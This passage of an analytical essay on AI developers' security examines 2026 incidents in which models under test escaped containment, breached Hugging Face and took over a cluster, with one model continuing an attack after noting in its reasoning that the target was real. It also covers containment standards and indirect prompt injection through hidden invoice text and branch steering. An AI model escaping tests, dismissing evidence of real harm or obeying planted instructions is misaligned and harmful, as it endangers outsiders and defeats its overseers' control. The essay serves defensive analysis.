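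OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it was not using on these tests. The system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and it already covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because it assumes the version in use in August, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. The decision not to stop the test in June is harder to excuse, because staff had already found agents misusing the service and stopping would have done little more than delay a test.

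AISI's incident needs yet another explanation. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a standard for sealing test environments would not have applied. Closer supervision might have helped, and AISI has since said it will add real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests.

The models' behaviour also contributed. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after stating in its written reasoning that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better-sealed environments would have contained the effects of these faults but not corrected them. Thallam's claim therefore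 holds for Anthropic's incidents and for much of the damage at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's models did outsmart the people containing them at the start.

### How secure the developers are now

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which is probably enough to stop criminal syndicates but not the leading state hacking groups. The essay offers little support for this rating. It cites reported lapses and the companies' own documents, but no inspection or test.

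The true level could be higher or lower. According to the essay, Anthropic already has at least one of the controls RAND lists for SL4, allowing only approved programs to run on certain machines. It has also made progress towards another, a limit on how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Having one or two of these controls isn't enough to reach SL4. Even SL3 may be too high an estimate, because the ASL-3 standard Anthropic set for itself didn't cover threats from sophisticated insiders in 2025, though the company may have closed that gap since.

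Anthropic recommends SL4 security for models past its research threshold, and it told investors it had met that threshold. If the estimate is about right, Anthropic's own security falls short of SL4.

The essay argues that the shortfall matters most for models that developers use only internally. Some of these are more capable than anything on sale, and some have no safeguards because researchers need to test them that way. Developers may never evaluate others for dangerous capabilities because they don't intend to release them. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at the "Critical" threshold needs extra security during development, whether or not the company releases it, but the framework gives few details of that security.

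A shortfall means that a developer has less security than it thinks it should, but more money might not have closed the gap in time. Some SL4 measures may take years to put in place. Others may cost more than they are worth, in which case the recommendation is too strict and the developer hasn't underinvested.

The companies' accounts of the incidents contain hardly any figures on spending. OpenAI's August post mentions "significant cost" without giving an amount. Anthropic is more specific about staff. In early April 2026, its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic then moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reassigned some researchers, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

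At an assumed cost of $500,000 per engineer per year, 150 engineers for three months cost about $19 million. The postponed features may have cost Anthropic more than that in lost sales, but investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, so it could evidently afford the work. The transfer doesn't show how many people normally work on security or how much the company spends on it in an ordinary year.

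The April effort could support either side. Anthropic noticed the problem itself and took people off products that earn money, which a company that ignored security would not do. But it acted only after its exposure had outgrown its defences. The effort also overlooked external test environments, and the first of the three incidents took place in one of them that month.

Gekker and colleagues, who interviewed experts, call for public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially" on their own. If such measures are worth their cost to society, even well-managed developers are underinvesting in them. The interviews don't establish which measures are worth that cost.

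### Rival explanations

Underinvestment is one of at least four possible explanations for the failures. They may also have come from unforeseeable threats, a shortage of security specialists, or the ordinary mistakes that any organisation makes.

Novelty explains part of the Hugging Face incident but almost none of Anthropic's, where the connection was open. Novelty also became a weaker excuse as the year went on. By September, OpenAI knew that its models looked for ways out, and an automatic shutdown, a fairly conventional safeguard, failed.

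A shortage of specialists probably played some role. Anthropic says that by spring it was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a person had to judge each one that its automated checks flagged. But it had too few reviewers for a pace it had chosen itself, and it solved much of the problem by freezing changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The 150 product engineers are further evidence that the shortage was only part of the problem, since a good deal of security work evidently didn't need people hired as security specialists.

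The case for ordinary error is stronger. Irregular specialises in AI security and Anthropic takes it seriously, yet the two firms misunderstood each other about something as basic as an internet connection. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. AISI let agents act on the open internet without adequate real-time monitoring, and commercial pressure can hardly explain that lapse because AISI is a government body with no products or competitors. This is only one case, though, and AISI contained its problem faster after finding it than OpenAI did in the summer.

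A mistake can also be a sign of underinvestment, because a company that spends more on checking catches more of its mistakes. Any company can get a setting wrong, but when a wrong setting in a test of hacking ability goes unnoticed from April to July, the company has probably spent too little on checking.

Together, the incidents are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic underinvested in containing their models during tests, at least until the summer of 2026. The evidence that they underinvest in protecting weights is much weaker, because it rests on a rough estimate of their security level and on Anthropic's own recommendation. None of this evidence shows that the companies underinvested because the harm fell on outsiders. OpenAI lost weeks of research because of its failures, so it had selfish reasons to prevent them, and like Equifax it may have just managed its security badly.

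Better data could separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Underinvestment | Security staff asked for a worthwhile measure, and managers refused or postponed it because of the cost or the delay |
| Novelty | Independent experts who see only what the developer knew beforehand miss the same weakness |
| Shortage of specialists | Security posts with funding stay empty even when the developer offers higher pay |
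| Ordinary error | Similar failures are about as common at well-funded organisations that have no commercial rivals |

OpenAI has disclosed some of the relevant facts voluntarily. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed questions about the Hugging Face breach that outsiders couldn't answer, including how long OpenAI took to detect it and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. OpenAI answered both in its August reports, to its own embarrassment. The California, New York and Illinois laws might not have required it to report the incident. Three of their four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or very large losses. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

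The August reports don't show whether anyone at OpenAI had proposed monitoring these tests earlier, what it would have cost or why it hadn't happened. Minutes and budget requests would show this, and an assessor inside the company could ask to read them. Response times are also worth tracking. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its models were doing in the summer, but an alert came within 15 minutes in September, after it had extended its monitoring. Such a large improvement within two months suggests that better detection had been available for some time.

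## Secure by design in the developer's own systems

OpenAI moved its frontier training offline only after its models had escaped twice. Secure by design makes security a requirement from the first design decision, so a developer following it would have decided how to isolate a model before building its training environment.

Secure by design normally includes two narrower ideas that people often confuse with it, secure by default and defence in depth. Secure by default means that a product arrives with its protections switched on, at no extra charge. Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection. The opposite of secure by design is bolting security on, which means adding it after a system is finished, when its structure is hard to change.

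In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on SL5, said some developers still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. A secure design would allow weights on only a few machines, and the developer would plan its research tools around that limit. A secure default would give a new employee's account no access to those machines. Defence in depth would add a cap on outgoing data in case somebody stole an account that did have access. A developer that adds security later has to find the copies people have already made, then rewrite the tools that depend on them.

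### Principles, guidelines and standards

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began promoting secure by design in April 2023. It gives software makers three principles:

1. Take ownership of customers' security outcomes.
2. Be radically transparent and accountable.
3. Make security the responsibility of the company's leaders, and organise the company accordingly.

CISA wrote its principles for ordinary software, where a flaw usually hurts the customer first. The first principle needs a broader reading to cover stolen weights, because most of the people a thief could harm with them are not the developer's customers.

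In November 2023 CISA and Britain's NCSC published AI security guidelines covering four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The British government then wrote a voluntary code of practice. Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code would be the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI first issued a technical specification, which UKAuthority describes as having 13 core principles and 72 trackable ones. It then turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

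The European standard also has 13 principles. Like the specification before it, it adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, to the four in the 2023 guidelines. This is useful for protecting weights, since a retired model can still be worth stealing if nobody deletes it. But the standard sets only a baseline, which will not stop an attack by a state. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it also targets systems meant for operational use. It may therefore exclude research models never meant for deployment, and a model of that kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

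American work has concentrated on data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks that train and run models. It leaves the site, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to separate work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the most widely used security standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were not designed for AI training. Conventional data centres, for example, inspect traffic as it enters or leaves, but training sends enormous volumes of data between machines inside the building, where there may be no inspection point. A training run also saves regular checkpoints to recover from crashes, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

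The foundation recommends an overlay, a set of additions to an existing standard, as the quickest way to fill these gaps. An overlay saves developers from starting again, but it keeps the older standard's length and paperwork.

### What SL5 would require

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay of this kind for the top of RAND's scale. It adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers, published it in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. This version mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, so a developer could meet all 43 controls and still fall short of SL5. The task force focused on these measures because it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

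| Requirement | What it depends on | Why it is hard to add later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shielded rooms with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling | The design of the building | The developer would have to rebuild around working computers |
| AI chips that can shut out the computer they sit in | The chip's architecture | Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip |
| Each group of machines with access to weights stays in one building | The choice of sites and the training method | A training run may already span several sites |
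| Vetted staff in every sensitive post | Recruitment, contracts and a vetting team | People already in those posts may fail the vetting or refuse it |

The server rooms follow US government rules for places that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double-doored entrances that stop one person from following another in. Computers leak faint radio signals that a spy can pick up and interpret, so the racks that hold the most sensitive models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

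The chips must isolate their memory from the host computer, encrypt what they send to one another, and run only signed code. Chipmakers must include these features before a design goes to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet the memory requirement because their isolation depends partly on the host's processor. A developer can ask for improvements, but few companies make such chips, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that this weakens the buyer's position.

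The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", smaller networks that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even a thief who has beaten every other defence can't get the weights out in a reasonable time.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit on outgoing data is 0.1 megabytes per second. A thief who used the whole connection unnoticed would need about 230 days, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Text takes up much less space. At about four bytes per token, the same connection carries 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. But a developer that wanted 50,000 agents would have to raise the limit to 10 megabytes per second, and the thief would then need just over two days.

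The protection thus weakens as the developer relies more on AI for its own research. The standard suggests ways to send less data out of the enclave, such as removing the model's written reasoning from answers or sending only a plan for weaker models to carry out. None of this protects know-how, which Thiergart notes can amount to a couple of lines of code.

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present. Someone at that level must also help approve any operation on the weights. Companies would vet people using a disclosure form modelled on the government's, but they can consult only sources that are lawfully open to them. The standard leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry, and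 many of its technical staff are not US citizens, so using the government's system would also be difficult.

Developers would have to inspect parts for tampering, test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, and pass their requirements on to subcontractors. Data sent between two sites must pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The standard also treats training data as a supply that an enemy could poison. Developers must keep outside data in a separate area for screening, although according to the standard, current screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

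**Test environments.** AI models may run research experiments only in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. A model that escaped from one, as OpenAI's did in July, could not reach the internet from the SL5 network. It might still reach the developer's other computers, as OpenAI's models did when they took over a cluster. Anthropic's incidents began in an environment run by an outside firm, so a developer would also need to require isolation in its contracts and check that contractors provide it. The first version of the standard contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though many of its defences against spies would help.

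### What isolation costs

The largest cost of SL5 may be lost sales. A network with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet, and Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep serving its models to users at SL5 at all. The standard is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research, for whom using a model internally may be worth more than selling it. Frontier developers still depend on customers for revenue, so for now SL5 suits only models that they have not released. To sell such a model later, a developer would need a copy outside the SL5 network, and a thief could target that copy instead.

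Researchers would also work more slowly. They couldn't write and run code interactively in a weight enclave, because every program would need testing and a signature first. This would hinder some safety research, such as work on how a model functions internally, which needs direct access to the weights. Large transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted drives, which, according to the standard, may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

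Thiergart said that the strict separation of information usual in US government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs", and that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near a data centre. The Task Force's standard therefore applies its strictest rules only to the enclaves. The wider network allows quick experiments and can include an office in San Francisco if the office has shielded rooms.

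Nobody has yet shown how much speed this compromise saves. Thiergart's remarks are informal judgments, but they deserve some weight because an advocate of SL5 has little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. The productivity objection is a strong argument against fully isolating every model today, but a much weaker one against preparing the buildings, chips and staff so that a developer could switch on full isolation later.

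### Building early or retrofitting

A developer that isn't sure it will need SL5 can build for it now or wait. Suppose, using invented figures, that building SL5 into a new data centre costs 100 and retrofitting it later costs 400. If the chance of needing it is p, waiting has an expected cost of 400p, so building early is cheaper when p exceeds 25%.

Discounting makes waiting more attractive, because money that the developer doesn't spend today can earn a return. At 10% a year, a bill for 400 due in three years is equivalent to about 301 now, which raises the threshold to 33%. A fast-growing company that could earn 30% a year on its money would build early only if p were above 55%.

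Delay, by contrast, lowers the threshold. While the retrofit is under way, the developer must either stop using its best model or run it without enough protection. If that period causes losses of 300, waiting costs 700 in all.

| Assumptions | Build early if the chance of needing it exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| Retrofit costs 400, no discounting | 25% |
| Need arises in 3 years, discounted at 10% | 33% |
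| Need arises in 5 years, discounted at 10% | 40% |
| Need arises in 3 years, discounted at 30% | 55% |
| Delay adds losses of 300, no discounting | 14% |
| Delay adds losses of 300 in 3 years, discounted at 10% | 19% |

A developer that stops using its model itself bears the losses from delay. One that keeps using its model with weak protection passes much of the risk to outsiders, and if it ignores their losses entirely, its threshold for building early is 33% instead of 19%. Between those figures, the developer would wait even though society would be better off if it built early. The externality that reduces a developer's spending on security can therefore also delay that spending too long.

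The developer's third choice is to prepare without building everything. Suppose it spends 20 now to reserve space, negotiate with chipmakers and start vetting staff, and this cuts the later cost from 400 to 120. Ignoring discounting and delay, the expected cost of preparing is 20 + 120p. This is cheaper than retrofitting without preparation when p is above 7%, and cheaper than building everything early when p is below 67%.

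This resembles the Task Force's own plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the aim is for developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. But cheap preparation is worth much less if the expensive work must be done early. If preparation cut the later cost only to 300, it would be the best choice only when p was between 20% and 27%. The standard's emphasis on buildings and chips suggests that a good part of the expense does come early.

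A fourfold difference in cost is plausible for a shielded building but much less plausible for software. OpenAI moved its frontier training offline within weeks of the September escape, so developers can retrofit some kinds of isolation quickly. If isolation costs 100 to build early and 110 rather than 400 to retrofit, building early saves money only when the chance of needing it is at least 91%. But after the escapes of 2026, there is little doubt that tests need basic isolation, and developers have no good financial reason to delay it.

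Anything built early may also be out of date when the developer needs it. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would have to do the whole retrofit anyway, the basic threshold doubles from 25% to 50%. The SL5 draft predates the summer's escapes, which may be one reason it contains so little about misaligned models. But some requirements go out of date much more slowly than others. A shielded wall blocks radio signals whatever model is running behind it, while a limit on outgoing data has to change with the size of the model and the number of agents. It makes sense to make the shielding permanent and review the data limit every few months.

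### When compliance replaces security

A developer can satisfy a standard without becoming secure, and the SL5 draft allows this by letting the developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify the shielded rooms. The Task Force lists the value of such self-certification, compared with government accreditation, among its open questions. An officer who refused to certify a new data centre would delay the employer's most expensive project, and would therefore face considerable pressure to approve it.

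Testing whether defences work helps more than adding paperwork. The control on outgoing data requires developers both to limit the flow and to test whether information can get out. A developer could plant a dummy file as large as the weights and hire a team to steal it. If the team succeeded, the defences would have failed, however complete the developer's documents were. A failed attempt would be some evidence that the defences can stop attackers of similar skill, but a major state would be far more skilled than the team.

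### CISA's voluntary pledge

In May 2024 CISA invited makers of business software to sign a Secure by Design pledge, which offers some evidence about what voluntary commitments achieve. It concerns the products that companies sell, so an AI developer could keep every promise in it and still guard its weights badly. According to CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, signatories promise to make a good-faith effort for a year towards seven goals:

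- more use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- fewer default passwords that are the same in every copy of a product;
- fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class;
- more customers installing security patches;
- a published policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them without fear of a lawsuit;
- prompt and accurate public records of flaws;
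- better logs, so that customers can detect intrusions.

The third goal is the closest to secure by design. For example, a company that writes new products in a memory-safe programming language rules out most memory errors, which attackers have exploited for decades. It no longer has to find and patch those errors one at a time.

Companies chose how to show their progress. For multi-factor authentication, a company could publish figures on customer use, or just a blog post about what it had done. A company that made no measurable progress was only encouraged to tell CISA what it had tried. CISA does not enforce the pledge or verify compliance, and it lists companies' progress reports without endorsing them. When the pledge began, ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* noted that signatories might pick the targets they liked and that CISA would have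 little recourse.

Six months in, CISA's Jack Cable told The Record that the pledge was helping companies make incremental improvements faster than before. He also discussed why CISA would not remove laggards from the list. Signatories were pleased with the terms, and one from the login company Okta called the goals "reachable". Modest goals can be sensible in a voluntary scheme, because ambitious ones might have attracted nobody. But if companies find the goals easy to accept, they may have met them without the pledge.

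It is easier to measure how many companies signed the pledge than how much it changed their security. The number of signatories grew from 68 at launch to 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Companies that already cared about security were probably the most willing to sign. CISA praised Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as an example of industry leadership, but Microsoft had launched it in November 2023, six months before the pledge. A count of reported vulnerabilities would also be hard to interpret, since CISA warns that the number may rise at first when a company looks harder for them.

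A fair test of the pledge would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Suppose the share of customers using multi-factor authentication rose from 40% to 60% among signatories, and from 38% to 55% among the others. The signatories' reports alone would show a gain of 20 percentage points, but 17 of those would probably have come without the pledge. Progress reports can't supply this comparison, because each company picks its own measures and non-signatories don't file reports. The reports therefore can't show that the pledge caused any particular improvement.

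The programme's leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left in April 2025 under the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer. TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reported that companies had been urging CISA to scale the campaign back. CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, said that the agency's approach would evolve but its commitment to the principles was "steadfast", according to TechRadar's *CISA loses two more cyber pros in resignations*. About 300 companies had signed by then, so the list has kept growing, though more slowly. Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) reported that the agency was still recovering from major staff cuts when it published a new four-year strategy in October 2026.

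Lord and Zabierek have since founded a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, which opened on 9 November 2026. Zabierek and Lord (2026) write in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that the industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety". They plan to measure the state of software security and try to change market forces and public policy. They are also asking for donations, which gives them a reason to stress the problem. But they ran the best-known voluntary programme in the field, and they now want to change the incentives as well.

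## Secure by design in models, agents and the code they write

Secure design also applies to the products a developer sells. The developer's first chance to keep a model from helping criminals break into networks is when it decides what the model will learn.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities during training. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

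Moonshot then tested the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The released version succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the security material.

The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%. The cuts therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, three more attempts would raise the released model's score from 81% to 96%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true gain would be smaller.

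Attackers can also choose another model. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, while Moonshot's own model scored 90.5% without the cuts. Between these two models, the cuts therefore lowered the best score available to attackers by less than five points, and even that difference will disappear once somebody publishes a stronger model.

Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. One reason the cuts did so little may be that K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which could already hack to some extent. Another is that exploiting a program takes much the same understanding as debugging it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at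 programming.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar data filtering, which leaves out collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' working methods. It also describes training the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. Moonshot went further by publishing a comparison of results with and without the filtering, which lets outsiders see how little the filtering achieved.

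A model that is worse at writing exploits is also somewhat less useful for defence, because a defender who can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that security will require deliberate investment in AI with offensive skills. But defenders can switch to DeepSeek's model as easily as attackers can, and those with access to the best closed models lose nothing, so the loss to defenders is probably about as small as the gain.

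A developer that keeps its weights private can train a model to hack and offer that skill only to customers it trusts. A developer of open models can't choose its users, so it has to decide before release what everyone will get. It can also delay the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay leaves the model as useful as before and gives software makers time to patch, but it doesn't protect anyone who fails to use that time.

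### What changes once the weights are public

The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can now train the model further on the material that Moonshot removed, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

The best evidence on how well filtering survives retraining by an attacker comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then retrained the models on 300 million tokens of such text, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this retraining substantially and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the team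 saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering alone was much easier to undo. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in, from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. After only 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly 75,000 words, the model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. The two results probably differ so much because predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering specialist questions about pathogens.

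Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. An attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. The model's general performance hardly changed, though it became somewhat worse at biology, the neighbouring subject. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters. If that trend continued up to models of Moonshot's size, about 3,000 times larger than the largest one tested, suppression could become a serious obstacle, but nobody has tested it there.

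Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but hacking draws on programming skill that comes from all over it. Their filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it in the prompt, and an agent with a web browser can look up published exploits. Some attackers may have trouble getting the data to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that one set of bioweapons-related documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Lists of known software flaws are free, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* points out that records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get.

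A developer can't easily wait until tests reveal a problem to decide whether to filter the training data. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a way to delete a capability from a finished model that would survive further training and leave other skills alone. In experiments with harmless stand-in capabilities, no method tested met all the requirements. This is a good argument for secure by design, since filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training and costs little at that stage.

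Moonshot's choice is also some evidence against the claim that developers ignore harm to outsiders. The company gave up performance that some customers would have wanted, mostly for the benefit of people who will never pay it. But Baptista reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot may have been preparing for that rule, and it gave up only a little performance.

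### Agents that read other people's text

An outsider can misuse an agent without touching the model's weights. Suppose a company asks an agent to read its email and summarise the unpaid invoices. One invoice contains a line in white text on a white background, instructing the reader to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent receives both the company's request and the invoice as text, and nothing reliably marks which instructions it should follow. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains, once an agent has login details or can take actions, the attack can leak data or make unauthorised changes.

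The oldest defence is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read invoices, not send email. If it can't send email, it can't forward the inbox even if the hidden text fools it, although it might still write a false summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having software outside the model enforce a list of permitted tools for each task, because filters that look for malicious text will sometimes fail. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Britain's NCSC also recommends least privilege and advises that before organisations connect an agent to real data, they decide who can stop it.

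Companies often don't follow this advice. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Gekker and colleagues found that experts ranked better permission systems for agents third among AI security priorities.

Least privilege has a limit, however, because some agents need the same combination of permissions that an attacker wants. An agent that answers customers' email, for example, has to read messages from strangers and send replies.

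### Planning before looking

One defence is to make the agent decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, for example to get last month's electricity bill from the supplier's website.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a complete program for the task, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner.
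2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to know what is on the screen, it asks a second model, which can look but can't change the plan.
3. A fixed check compares the second model's description with a condition in the plan, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?", and returns true or false.
4. The software follows the matching branch and carries out the action already written there, for example a click at the position the second model found.

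A hidden instruction to email the bill to a stranger has no effect, even if it goes undetected, because the plan contains no such step and nothing on the screen can add one.

It does make planning laborious. The average plan had 213 lines of code with about 40 branches, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working without the restriction. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because writing a careful plan helped them.

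Whether protecting an agent is worth the drop in completed tasks depends on who bears the losses from attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unprotected agent completes 70% of its tasks and a protected one 40%. If each completed task is worth $5, protection costs the company $1,500 per thousand tasks. Suppose also that protection prevents one successful attack per thousand tasks, which would cost the company $1,000 and its customers' contacts another $1,000. The company would leave the agent unprotected, since it would spend $1,500 to avoid a $1,000 loss, although protection would save the company and the contacts $500 overall.

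The design is also open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan included closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code or asking a second vision model catches some of these tricks, but the researchers found ways around each check. The design also can't handle a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the plan has to come from the untrusted text.

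Agents that work through text commands may lose less usefulness when protected than agents that click, because a security rule can refer to a command with an obvious meaning, such as sending an email, more easily than to a click. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels untrusted data and tracks where it goes, so that it can block actions the data has influenced. The paper reports only a "modest loss in utility". *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent read untrusted material and pass short hints to another, which acts. The paper describes the result as secure by design, but the security depends on the assumption that short malicious messages rarely fool frontier models. That may be true today, but the system's structure doesn't guarantee it.

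### When a better agent is a bigger liability

Companies tend to give more capable agents more access, since an agent that can do more is more useful with more to work on. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the Gordon-Loeb approach to a company that adopts AI under these conditions. The company chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

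(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the company is organised to use it, and λ is how damaging a breach would be. The first two terms are the benefit of using AI minus the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from breaches. The chance of a breach, α/(α + d), rises with deployment, α, and falls with security spending, d. The damage, λαθ, rises with capability because a more capable agent has more access.

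If λθ is at least 1, the company does best by spending d = α(√(λθ) − 1) on security. The best level of deployment, as long as it is positive, is then

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

Improving the AI raises the first term but reduces the total through the last term. When θ is below λ, the reduction is larger than the gain, so the company uses less of the AI as it improves. Choi calls this the deployment paradox.

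The table uses made-up values, λ = 4 and μ = 6. In the last column, the company keeps the agent's access at the level that suits an AI of capability 1, however capable the AI becomes.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment if access grows | Security spending if access grows | Deployment if access stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

When the AI's capability rises from 1 to 4 and its access grows with it, the company uses AI less, spends more than twice as much on security, and its profit falls from 8 to 4.5. Profit returns to 8 only when capability reaches 9. If access stays fixed, every improvement in capability raises profit.

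The last column assumes that limiting access doesn't make the AI less useful, but Foerster and colleagues' result contradicts this. If the restrictions cut the AI's effective capability to 57%, deployment would be about 3.6, 5.3 and 8.1 in the three rows. Restricting the agent would then be a mistake with the weakest AI but clearly worthwhile with the two stronger ones.

The problem is worse when breaches also harm outsiders. Suppose that capability is 4 and that a breach costs society as a whole four times what it costs the company, so λ is 1 for the company and 4 for society. The company would choose a deployment of 7 and spend 7 on security, while society would prefer a deployment of 3 and spending of 9. The company therefore spends too little on security and uses too much AI, and a rule that only raised its security budget would correct just the first problem.

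Choi's paper is theoretical and contains no data on companies' deployment decisions. It acknowledges that capability and access need not rise together, and that the paradox weakens when companies practise least privilege. A company could also keep its older model. The practical lesson is that permissions matter more as agents improve, which gives companies a selfish reason to fix them.

### Flaws in AI-written code

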